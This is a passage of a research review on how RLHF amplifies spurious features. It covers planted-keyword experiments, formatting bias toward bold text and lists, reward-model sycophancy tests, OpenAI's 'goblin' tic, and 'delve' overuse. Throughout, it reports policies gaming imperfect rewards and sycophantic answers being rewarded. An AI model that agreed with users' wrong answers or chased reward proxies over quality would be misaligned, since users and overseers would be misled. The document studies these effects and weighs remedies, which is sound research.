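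The same experiment shows that the formula should use the covariance rather than the effect of a feature in isolation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also forecast the change from how much reward fell when they deleted a feature and left the rest of the response alone, which is close to a matched-pair test. Those forecasts explained only 50% of the change overall, and 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. Longer responses often had the formatting that the new reward models favoured, so they gained reward even though the value of length itself had not directly changed. For a planted keyword, the calculation should likewise use the reward gap on the policy's own responses (8.48 in the main experiment by Hahm and colleagues) rather than the difference on matched pairs (0.61).

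### Rewards outside the training range

The formula for the feature rate uses the reward model's scores whether they are right or wrong, so it still holds when the reward model is mistaken. Mistakes do matter for predicting whether the responses will improve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on responses like those in its training data and still fail on the responses an optimised policy produces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed such a failure. Besides formatting and length, they forecast the gap between the reward the policy was trained on and the scores of two stronger reward models. Early in training, this forecast ranked the edited reward models almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.94), but by the end the ranking had reversed (−0.77). The forecasts for formatting and length still held.

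True reward rises only slowly with more preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could reach with best-of-N, for N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

Strong optimisation also makes $m_1$ and $m_0$ hard to estimate. With normal rewards, the ideal policy's average reward within each group is $\kappa\sigma$ standard deviations above the initial average. If $\kappa\sigma = 3$, the initial policy produces a response with at least that reward about once in 740 attempts, so a sample of 128 will probably contain none. One way round this is to measure again during training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, along the path of ideal policies, the derivative of the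 feature rate with respect to $\kappa$ equals the covariance between feature and reward under the current policy. A fresh sample from a checkpoint can therefore be used to estimate how the feature rate will change next.

### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested the sign of the prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct them. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Under each reward model, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

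They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model, which answered without either instruction. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as predicted. This is partly unsurprising, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But it does show that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers can predict how best-of-N shifts sycophancy in another model's ordinary answers.

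The 30% to 40% figure is less secure. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured an encouraging style. One of their prompt templates also has the user suggest the correct answer, in which case agreeing would be right. Because the balanced sample contains 64 answers of each kind for every prompt, we can't use it to estimate how often a model would agree without being told to, so the size of the shift remains unknown even where its sign is clear.

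They also compared an existing PPO-trained model with the version before PPO and found more sycophancy after training. That fits the theory, but without a matching model trained on a reward that favoured corrections, the comparison can't show that the reward gap caused the increase.

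## What happened when policies were optimised

To show that a correlation in the data changed a policy, researchers have to set the correlation before training and measure the policy afterwards. Hahm and colleagues did this most fully. They started with the 5,120 preference pairs described earlier, each containing the best and worst of four responses from their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for PPO and for best-of-N with N up to 16. They also applied DPO directly to the pairs. They then generated answers to 500 test prompts and counted how many contained "AI". To measure quality, they had GPT-4.1 compare each answer with one from the initial policy and counted a tie as half a win.

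### Strong correlation

At the strong level, where answers with the keyword were good and answers without it were bad, PPO and DPO both raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 0.194 to 1.00. Best-of-16 raised it from 0.20 to 0.60.

Best-of-N levelled off at a lower keyword rate because it can only select from responses the policy already produces for each prompt. This policy used the keyword in 42.4% of its responses to prompts containing "can you" (about a fifth of HH-RLHF prompts) and in 11.8% of its responses to other prompts. For some prompts, none of 512 sampled responses contained the keyword, so no practical value of N would help. If the policy had used the keyword in 20% of its responses to every prompt, best-of-16 could have reached 97%.

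PPO and DPO change parameters that all prompts share, so a habit rewarded on one prompt can carry over to prompts where the policy almost never showed it. The formula for the ideal policy omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately. The formula could also give a rate of 100% from a tiny starting rate at the optimisation strength used for PPO. But PPO learns only from responses it samples, so carry-over between prompts is the more likely explanation.

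The KL penalty barely discouraged the keyword in the PPO runs. Raising the keyword's rate from 19.4% to 100% without changing anything else produces a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.194)$, or 1.64, which lowers the reward by 0.0016 points at a penalty weight of 0.001. The policy's responses with the keyword scored 8.48 points higher than those without it, so the average gain was about 6.8 points.

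A larger weight might not have changed much on most prompts, since even at a weight of 1 the penalty for the same move would be only 1.64 points. It would have mattered on prompts where the keyword was very rare. If the keyword started at a probability of one in a million, the move would have a KL divergence of 13.8, and at a weight of 1 the penalty would exceed the reward gap. These comparisons assume that every prompt has the average reward gap, which is only roughly true.

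The win rate against the initial policy rose along with the frequency of the keyword. In published examples from PPO training, the policy gives harmful advice at first, and by the end it gives helpful, safe answers that mention AI repeatedly. A developer who tracked only the win rate would have judged the run successful. The initial policy was easy to beat, though, because about four in five of its answers were plain ones, which it had learned from deliberately unhelpful and harmful examples.

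Hahm and colleagues report a rank correlation of 1.00 between keyword rate and win rate for both DPO and best-of-N, with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value is too small for best-of-N, which has only five values of N, because two unrelated series of five would have a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, about once in 60 times. The correlation itself is unsurprising when the better answers contain the keyword.

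### Weaker correlation

Best-of-16 raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2% at the weak level but didn't raise it at the negligible level. Percentage points are a poor way to compare runs that start from different rates, so the last column below gives the change in the odds (the number of responses with the keyword for each one without it).

| Correlation and method | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
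|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, PPO or DPO | 19.4% | 100% | More than 800 |
| Strong, best-of-16 | 20% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Weak, best-of-16 | 11.0% | 33.2% | 4.0 |
| Negligible, best-of-16 | Not given | No rise | – |

A small but consistent advantage in quality was therefore enough to triple the keyword's rate. The difference between sixfold and fourfold is less certain. With 500 test prompts per rate, and assuming independent samples, the 95% intervals are about 4.5- to 8.0-fold for the strong level and 2.9- to 5.6-fold for the weak one. They overlap, so chance could account for much of the difference.

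How much best-of-N raises the odds of keyword use also depends on how the keyword is spread over prompts, so two policies with the same quality gap can have very different results. In a policy trained on the strong-level answers without the special phrase, keyword use rose from 45.4% to 97.2% under best-of-16, which multiplies the odds by about 42. Its good answers were no better than those of the main policy, but it used the keyword at a similar rate whether or not the prompt contained "can you", so best-of-N more often had an answer with the keyword to select.

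Hahm and colleagues conclude that a correlation between bias and quality is necessary for amplification. The results at the negligible level are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the labels at that level leaned slightly against the keyword.

### The policy or the reward model

In the main experiment, the policy's better answers contained the keyword, and the reward model had learned to favour it. Either could have made the policy use the keyword more often. To separate the two, Hahm and colleagues ran further experiments with only one of them present. A check on the policies used for one of these experiments covers the case where both were absent.

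| | Reward model favours the keyword | Reward model disfavours the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy's better answers contain it** | 20% to 60% (best-of-16); 19.4% to 100% (PPO, DPO) | Rises with N under all four outside reward models (best-of-N) |
| **Policy has no planted link** | 10.0% to 21.4% and 11.0% to 15.0% (PPO, two policies) | 15.6% to 13.4% and 17.6% to 14.8% (best-of-4 to best-of-16, same two policies) |

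Shapira and colleagues showed that the covariance between a feature and reward among the initial policy's responses determines whether optimisation increases or decreases that feature. Either cause can make the covariance positive.

When the linked policy was paired with each of four outside reward models, the keyword became more common as N grew. These reward models had never seen the biased pairs, and each scored the plain version higher in most matched pairs. The keyword can therefore become more common even when the reward model doesn't favour it.

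The rewards for the policy's own responses show why. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so the last column, calculated from the published averages, divides the reward gap by each model's standard deviation.

| Reward model | Keyword version wins matched pairs | Reward gap on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased pairs | 76.9% | 2.2 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | 2.0 |
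| SARM | 13.8% | About 2 |
| URM | 12.9% | 2.0 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 1.3 |

Three of the outside models separated the two kinds of response almost as sharply as the biased one did. The figures are approximate because the standard deviations include differences between prompts, which don't affect selection. They still suggest that most of the rise from 20% to 60% would have happened with a reward model that had no preference for the keyword. Results on matched pairs also predicted the gap poorly. URM rejected the keyword most often on them, yet its gap on the policy's own responses was larger than QRM's.

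PPO could give a different result, because it can change the answers as well as choose among them. If the policy happened to write a good answer without the keyword, an outside reward model would tend to score it even higher, so the keyword might become more common at first and then less common. Hahm and colleagues used the outside models only for best-of-N, so this is untested.

**Unlinked policy, biased reward model.** For the opposite case, the researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 10,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Starting from these same models, they then trained reward models on the original biased pairs and ran PPO. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the keyword's frequency had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model.

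If each rate comes from 500 prompts, the rise in the Qwen model is far too large to be chance, but the rise in the Llama model could be, since a difference that large would turn up by luck about 6% of the time. The keyword rate and win rate tended to rise together during training in both models, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama. The experiment therefore shows, mainly on the evidence of the Qwen model, that a skewed dataset can teach a policy a habit it didn't have before.

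The effect is much smaller than in the linked policy, even though PPO usually optimises the reward more strongly than best-of-N. This would be expected if the reward model's scores depend mostly on quality and only slightly on the keyword itself, because an ordinary policy can score well on quality without mentioning AI.

**Unlinked policy, outside reward model.** To check that the two smaller models had no link of their own, Hahm and colleagues applied best-of-N with SARM, one of the outside reward models. As N rose from 4 to 16, the keyword rate fell from 15.6% to 13.4% in the Qwen model and from 17.6% to 14.8% in the Llama model. These drops are small enough that they could be noise, but there is no sign of a rise.

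However, this comparison starts at N = 4, and the same policies had much lower rates before PPO (10.0% and 11.0%). Either the two tests used different prompts or sampling settings, or picking the best of four had already made the keyword more common. The second explanation would mean that these models had a weak natural link between the keyword and good answers, and that this link caused part of the rise under PPO. Publishing the rate at N = 1 would show which explanation is correct.

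Together, the cells show that a link in the policy is enough to spread the keyword, and that a biased reward model is probably enough too. They can't show how much each contributes when both are present, because the experiments also differ in base model and optimisation method. To measure this, a researcher would need to train the same base model with and without the link, then run PPO on each version twice, once with a biased reward model and once with an unbiased one.

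### Other features, prompts and base models

Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other features. Three promoted a brand (Tesla, Nike or Coca-Cola), three conveyed political or social messages such as populism, and three were behaviours that would serve the model itself, such as asking users for more information. All nine became more common as N grew.

The preference data was similar each time. The feature appeared only in the chosen response in 32% to 43% of pairs, and only in the rejected response in at most 1.5%. For Tesla, the second figure was 0.02%, which is one pair if the dataset again had 5,120 pairs.

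The nine runs all used the same method, contrasting accurate answers with bad ones, so they show that a feature's content matters little once the feature is correlated with response quality. They don't show how easily such a correlation arises. Some of the features may also be partly useful. For example, asking for more information is sometimes the best reply to a vague question, in which case a labeller would have reason to prefer it.

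The researchers also tested prompts from three public datasets (HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF), keeping the policy fixed and building new pairs and a new reward model for each. The keyword rate again rose with N on all three. They attribute this to the phrase "can you", which also occurs in those datasets, but their own counts suggest that the phrase contributed little.

| Prompts from | Prompts with "can you" | Pairs with "AI" only in the chosen response |
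|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 20.1% | 41.2% |
| HelpSteer | 5.7% | 30.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 4.1% | 30.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 11.6% | 37.8% |

Even if every HelpSteer prompt with the phrase had produced such a pair, these pairs would make up only 5.7% of the data, assuming a random sample of prompts. Most of the skew must have come from prompts without the phrase. This is plausible because the policy still used the keyword in 11.8% of its responses to those prompts. At that rate, about 40% of them would have at least one keyword response among the four, and the ranking would usually put it first. The effect also appeared in the policy trained without the phrase, which confirms that it doesn't depend on the phrase.

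With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the keyword rate rose from 24.4% at N = 1 to 38.6%, 55.4%, 66.4% and then 78.2% at N = 16. The odds rose by a factor of about 11, compared with six for the Qwen policy. This doesn't show that Llama models are more susceptible, because the two policies started at different rates and their rates may have varied differently across prompts.

### Bold text and lists

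Zhang and colleagues planted a preference in the reward model instead of a link in the policy. Their baseline reward model's training data contained none of the formatting under study. They also used reward models trained with added preference pairs that favoured bold text, lists or both. The policies were ordinary Llama 3 models, which already format their answers.

Best-of-N and offline DPO were tested on Llama-3-8B-it, the chat model that already used a lot of formatting. When best-of-N used a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists, the share of responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The odds of each format rose by a factor of about 1.4, much less than for the planted keyword.

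For offline DPO, the policy wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst response to each prompt. All four reward models, including the baseline, produced policies that used more bold text and more lists than Llama-3-8B-it. The baseline also increased the use of both under best-of-N. The reward model with added bold pairs led to more bold text than the baseline or the model with only list pairs added. Adding both kinds of pair led to more bold text and more lists than the baseline.

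Zhang and colleagues take the baseline result as evidence that deleting formatted examples doesn't fully remove the bias. Remaining bias might explain the rise in bold text, but on matched pairs the baseline had almost no preference for lists. Lists could still have spread if Llama's list answers were longer or better than its other answers, just as the keyword spread under the outside reward models. Comparing the baseline's average reward for Llama's own answers with and without lists would test this.

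For PPO and online DPO, Zhang and colleagues switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, which rarely used bold text. All runs in the table used the reward model biased towards both formats. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers to a GPT-4 model's answers, corrected for length. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems with known answers.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K |
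|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Offline DPO drew all its responses from the initial policy, while online DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and drew new responses from the updated policy each time. Both queried the reward model the same number of times. After one round, online DPO had about as much formatting as offline DPO had after all 60,000 prompts, and formatting increased much further over the next two rounds.

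Bold text shows how this builds up. At the starting rate of 0.37%, a set of five responses to the same prompt includes a bold one about 2% of the time, so offline DPO has few bold examples to learn from. At 4.2%, close to the rate after the first round, about 19% of sets include one. Each round therefore produces more bold responses for the next round to reward. Zhang and colleagues also reset the reference policy after every round, so the penalty no longer counted changes from earlier rounds.

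The win rate against the GPT-4 model roughly tripled under online DPO, while scores on maths and programming tests moved by only a few points in either direction. The answers may still have improved in ways those tests don't measure. But some of the increase in win rate is probably due to formatting, because GPT-4 strongly prefers bold text on matched pairs and the win rate is corrected only for length.

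These runs don't show how much of the increase came from the added pairs, because none of the published runs from Llama-3-8B-SFT used the baseline reward model. Zhang and colleagues list two models from earlier papers that started from the same checkpoint but used reward models trained on larger collections of preference data. The one trained with online DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, compared with 26.9% for the model trained with the deliberately biased reward model. The one trained with PPO used bold text in 7.85% of its responses and lists in 57.4%. Formatting can evidently increase a lot without deliberately added pairs, so the comparison of reward models on Llama-3-8B-it is better evidence of their effect.

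### Untested correlations and larger models

In the keyword experiment, the response with the keyword won at least 97% of mixed pairs at the strong and weak correlation levels and 38% at the negligible level. Most ordinary features probably lie in between. Hahm and colleagues trained one reward model in that range when they tested a remedy. They added pairs whose rejected answer came from a different prompt, and the response with the keyword then won about 72% of mixed pairs. PPO with this reward model still raised the keyword rate to as much as 67%. However, this run can't show what a weaker correlation would do, because it used the policy from the main experiment, whose better answers contained the keyword.

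A feature may spread only above some threshold between 38% and 97%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) varied a correlation in smaller steps in a different setting, where language-model agents were trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use tools. A superficial cue in the prompt matched the type of task in a chosen share of the training examples. When that share was 80% or more, the agents showed a clear habit of searching for information on maths problems that didn't need it. At 70% and below, the habit largely disappeared.

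That experiment had no preference labels, and the paper leaves open whether the threshold holds for other cues or larger training runs. The formulas for the ideal policy contain no threshold, since any positive covariance raises the feature rate under weak optimisation. A finite training run could still appear to have one, because a slight preference may not have time to change the rate visibly. Training policies on datasets in which the response with the feature wins 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of mixed pairs would show whether the feature rate rises smoothly.

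Hahm and colleagues tested the weak and negligible levels only with best-of-N. At the strong level, PPO reached 100% while best-of-16 reached only 60%, so PPO might also push the weak level well past 33%. They ran the main PPO experiment with two random seeds. That is enough to show the direction of such a large change, but too few to measure how much its speed varies between runs.

The two groups optimised only policies with three to eight billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to run online DPO and PPO on a model the size of Llama-70B. A more capable policy may write more good answers without the feature, which would weaken the correlation in its own preference data, but it may also learn a rewarded feature from fewer examples.

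## Comparing controlled data with ordinary preference data

In ordinary preference data, responses with bold text or lists seem to win roughly 55% to 80% of mixed pairs, depending on the dataset and its labellers. This range falls between the weak and negligible levels in the keyword experiments.

### Estimating the correlation from published counts

Anyone who has a dataset can count its mixed pairs directly. Published statistics often give only two rates: the share of preferred responses that contain the feature, $p_w$, and the share of rejected responses that do, $p_l$. If both responses contain it in a share $m$ of the pairs, the feature wins this fraction of the mixed pairs:

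$$\frac{p_w - m}{p_w + p_l - 2m}$$

When $p_w$ is larger than $p_l$, the fraction is smallest at $m = 0$, where it equals $p_w/(p_w+p_l)$. The two published rates therefore give a lower limit on the fraction.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published such rates for four datasets. RLHFlow-Preference merges many public datasets, and LMSYS-Arena records users' votes between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 labeled AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. The "at least" columns show the results of applying the formula to these rates.

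| Dataset | Bold, preferred and rejected | Bold wins at least | Lists, preferred and rejected | Lists win at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | 2.4%, 1.7% | 58% | 15.0%, 10.8% | 58% |
| LMSYS-Arena | 7.6%, 4.5% | 63% | 38.8%, 31.7% | 55% |
| AlpacaEval | 32.1%, 9.3% | 78% | 57.2%, 43.0% | 57% |
| UltraFeedback | 3.3%, 2.0% | 62% | 34.2%, 23.3% | 59% |

The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because some requests lead almost any model to write a list. If 20% of LMSYS-Arena pairs had a list in both responses, lists would win 62% of the pairs with a list in only one response, instead of 55%. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted directly and got 65.5% for lists, which is close to this range, but only 54.4% for jargon. Other features hardly correlate with the labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found politeness markers almost equally often in chosen and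 rejected responses, and found that longer answers were only slightly more likely to win.

In the thousand-pair example, a quality gap of half a standard deviation meant that the response with the feature was preferred in 64% of the mixed pairs. A controlled dataset meant to resemble ordinary formatting would need a gap of about that size. At the "weak" keyword level, the figure is 97%, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations.

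In a large dataset, even a weak correlation can mean that many more pairs favor a feature than oppose it. Among the 700,000 pairs in RLHFlow-Preference, those with bold text only in the preferred response outnumber those with bold text only in the rejected response by about 4,600, or 0.66% of the dataset. About 500 inserted pairs were enough to give Zhang and colleagues' reward model a strong preference for bold, though their dataset was smaller and had no other bold text.

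The AlpacaEval figures suggest one way such correlations arise without anyone deliberately introducing them. Several high-ranking models on that benchmark used bold text in 84% to 96% of their answers, so bold partly identifies which model wrote an answer. If those models also write better answers, bold correlates with quality for the same reason "AI" did in the keyword data, which is that the source of the better answers uses it more often. GPT-4's preference for bold may also have helped these models rank highly, and the counts can't separate the two explanations.

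Zhang and colleagues describe the biases in UltraFeedback as less pronounced, perhaps because GPT-4 scored qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately. The bias toward bold text is weaker in UltraFeedback than in AlpacaEval. But for lists, the gap between preferred and rejected responses is 10.9 percentage points in UltraFeedback and 7.2 in the human votes of LMSYS-Arena, so scoring qualities separately doesn't reliably remove a preference for formatting.

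### How a reward model can exceed its data

Zhang and colleagues also used matched pairs to test FsfairX, a reward model trained on RLHFlow-Preference. The table compares its choices with the limits calculated from its training data.

| Feature | Wins mixed pairs in the training data | Wins matched pairs under FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | At least 58% | 95.5% |
| List | At least 58% | 68.5% |
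| Link | At least 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, ...") | At least 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | At most 49% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | At most 45% | 15.0% |

The reward model is biased in the same direction as its data on all six features, and its bias seems much stronger. Part of the difference comes from how the two percentages are calculated. Suppose labellers choose the bold version of two otherwise identical answers 58% of the time. The best-fitting reward for bold is then $\ln(58/42)$, about 0.32. A reward model with that weight ranks the bold version first in 100% of such pairs, because its scores contain no randomness.

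A fairer comparison would use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each reward difference into a probability, then average the probabilities. Even a modest average could matter under strong optimisation.

This explanation covers a reward model that exaggerates its labellers' preference, but not one that has the opposite preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs of such opposite preferences. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 matched pairs per feature and the majority of three human judgements on each pair. Having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

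In the linear model described earlier, human choices on matched pairs measure only the labeller's liking for the feature, $t$, while the reward model's weight on the feature also includes credit for the higher quality of answers that contained it. A reward model can therefore give higher scores to jargon that people slightly dislike if good answers in the training data often contained it.

Another contributing factor, Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, is that people may notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers. Their participants were also not the people who labelled the training data. With 100 pairs per feature, the average of −0.12 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the evidence that people dislike these features is much weaker than the evidence that the reward model gives higher scores to answers with them.

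Some of their 39.4% disagreement rate, averaged over models and features, reflects close calls on which people would also disagree with each other. People favoured the flattering answer about half of the time. A reward model that also chose it half of the time, but independently of people's choices, would disagree with them on 50% of pairs even with no overall preference for flattery.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

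OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a commercial case that resembles the keyword experiments. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the investigation to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, which it did not find especially alarming at the time.

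The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other responses did.

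OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This is a share of datasets, not of comparisons, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21 (16 out of 21). If the reward favored neither kind of output and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven among 21 datasets would occur about 3% of the time.

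The audit measured the reward gap on the model's own outputs, so it can't show whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful than answers that don't. This reward was meant to measure playfulness, so playfulness was the equivalent of quality here, and "goblin" was the feature correlated with it. Even a reward that judged playfulness perfectly could have produced this gap. Matched pairs of equally playful answers, with and without creatures, would show whether the words themselves raised the reward.

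The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. In the keyword experiment, PPO similarly spread "AI" to prompts on which the policy had rarely used it.

OpenAI describes a second route, in which the model's outputs are reused as training data. Some rewarded outputs contained the tic, the model then produced it more often, and those outputs went into supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin"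 more than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with the tic spreading through reused outputs, although the two models will have differed in many other ways.

OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex telling GPT-5.5 to avoid these creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder article *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

Unlike in the keyword experiments, nobody chose the correlation between goblins and reward. OpenAI also published no control run in which it trained the same model without the Nerdy reward or without the reused outputs. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March, but the personality had produced two thirds of them, so they would have fallen whatever had caused the habit. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward either, so preference labels may have played no part in it. The case is good evidence that a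 reward can spread an unintended word through a commercial model, but weaker evidence about ordinary preference data.

### Do raters prefer "delve"?

Human raters' preferences may also explain another set of overused words. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 such words that had spiked without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They then tested whether people prefer texts containing these words.

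ChatGPT-3.5 rewrote short abstracts in two versions, one with at least three of the words and one with none. The researchers recruited 201 participants in India and kept 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In the 15 pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without the words about 8 percentage points more often than chance (p = 0.023). In the other 15, they chose the version with the words about 2 points more often, which is well within chance. Juzek and Ward call the experiment inconclusive, partly because forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse.

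In the second experiment of *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, one with preference training and one without. They scored each word by how much more the preference-trained version used it. That version then wrote 500 variants of each of 50 abstracts, without being forced to use particular words. They discarded variants containing the best-known AI words, including "delve", and selected 30 pairs of similar length with the largest difference in score. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded inattentive participants, 213 people and 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the variant with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

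Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test assumes that all ratings are independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its reported z-value of 33.2 is for a test of whether the share differs from zero, rather than from 50%, which is the relevant comparison. It implies a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%.

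The two experiments therefore disagree less than their main results suggest. With 607 ratings, the first had a margin of error of about four points and could easily have missed a preference of 2.4 points. For its pairs without an opening "delve", ratings leaned the same way as in the second experiment. Both experiments found signs that conspicuous words put people off. In the second, participants chose the wordier variant in 54.5% of ratings when it lacked "nuanced" and in 46.6% when it included that word, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

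"Nuanced" was also the word whose use had grown most in Llama, about 84-fold. Raters may have liked it before it became known as an AI word, in which case today's participants can't reproduce the judgements used to train the models. A general preference of 52.4% is also too small to explain such a rise. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10, so at $\beta = 0.1$ an ideal optimiser would multiply the odds of a feature by only about 2.6.

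As the keyword experiment showed, however, preference training may spread a word even if raters have no preference for it. The 2024 experiment mainly tests whether raters like such words, so even a firm negative result would not rule this out. A test would need to check whether a model's answers containing "delve" or "nuanced" tend to be better in other ways.

### Newer reward models

The judges that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited four reward models close to the state of the art and an older one based on DeBERTa. They did not test bold text or lists, so it is unclear whether those preferences have faded. Several other biases remain, and one has changed direction.

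One test of length bias paired incorrect answers to school maths problems with either concise correct answers (171 words on average) or padded correct answers (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually preferred it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with padded answers than with concise ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

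All five models still gave a wrong answer a higher reward when it was stated confidently than when it was hedged, and hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the correct one on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right.

The audit also supports the idea that reward models learn whose writing tends to be preferred. Fein and colleagues measured how closely each response resembled the output of a particular language model, relative to nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They suggest that reward models learn to recognise the styles of a few model families because preference datasets are filled with those families' output.

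### When the feature is a merit

A preference for lists or length may not be a bias. Three phone contracts are easier to compare in a list than in a paragraph, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. If these features do make answers better, a reward model that favours them has learned something true about quality.

Lists provide the best evidence for this. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the matched pairs for structure, the lowest rate of the five features, and that the models and people favoured structured answers about equally often. Training the reward models against lists then moved them slightly further from human judgement. The newer models in the 2026 audit show the harm of the opposite mistake, since some preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

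People can prefer a format that doesn't help them. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where users vote between chatbot answers, notes that some users may not read both answers and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead. It also notes that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine preference. Someone who skims can take a list as a sign of a careful answer even when the answer isn't careful. More votes of the same kind can't show whether lists help readers. A better test would give people the same content with and without the list and measure how well they understand it or how quickly they finish a task.

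A feature that is useful in moderation can also become a problem under optimisation. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a format people like can cause trouble, because a policy can add formatting more easily than it can improve its content. A reward model that has learned only that lists are better on average will score them higher even where they are out of place.

Another difficulty is deciding whose preferences count. Juzek and Ward point out that a model can match the tastes of the people who rated its answers and still annoy its users, and they leave open whether developers should intervene.

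The objection is weak for the planted keyword, because constant references to AI don't improve an answer about an unrelated topic such as sourdough starters. It is also weak for vagueness, which people rarely want in an answer to a scientific question. It is stronger for lists and length, so the counts from ordinary data give only an upper limit on how much of those preferences is spurious. For example, lists win 65.5% of mixed pairs, but some of those wins may reflect good judgement.

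## Detecting and reducing the effect

If every good answer in a preference dataset contains the spurious feature and every poor one lacks it, no training method can determine from the labels alone whether the labeller cared about quality or the feature. The toy reward model showed this for a keyword, and *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves it for any feature perfectly correlated with quality, including continuous ones such as length.

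A remedy has to add information that the dataset lacks. Developers can add pairs that break the correlation between the feature and quality, or they can specify the feature and configure the training procedure to disregard it. But correcting the reward model may not be enough, since the keyword "AI" also spread under outside reward models that penalized it.

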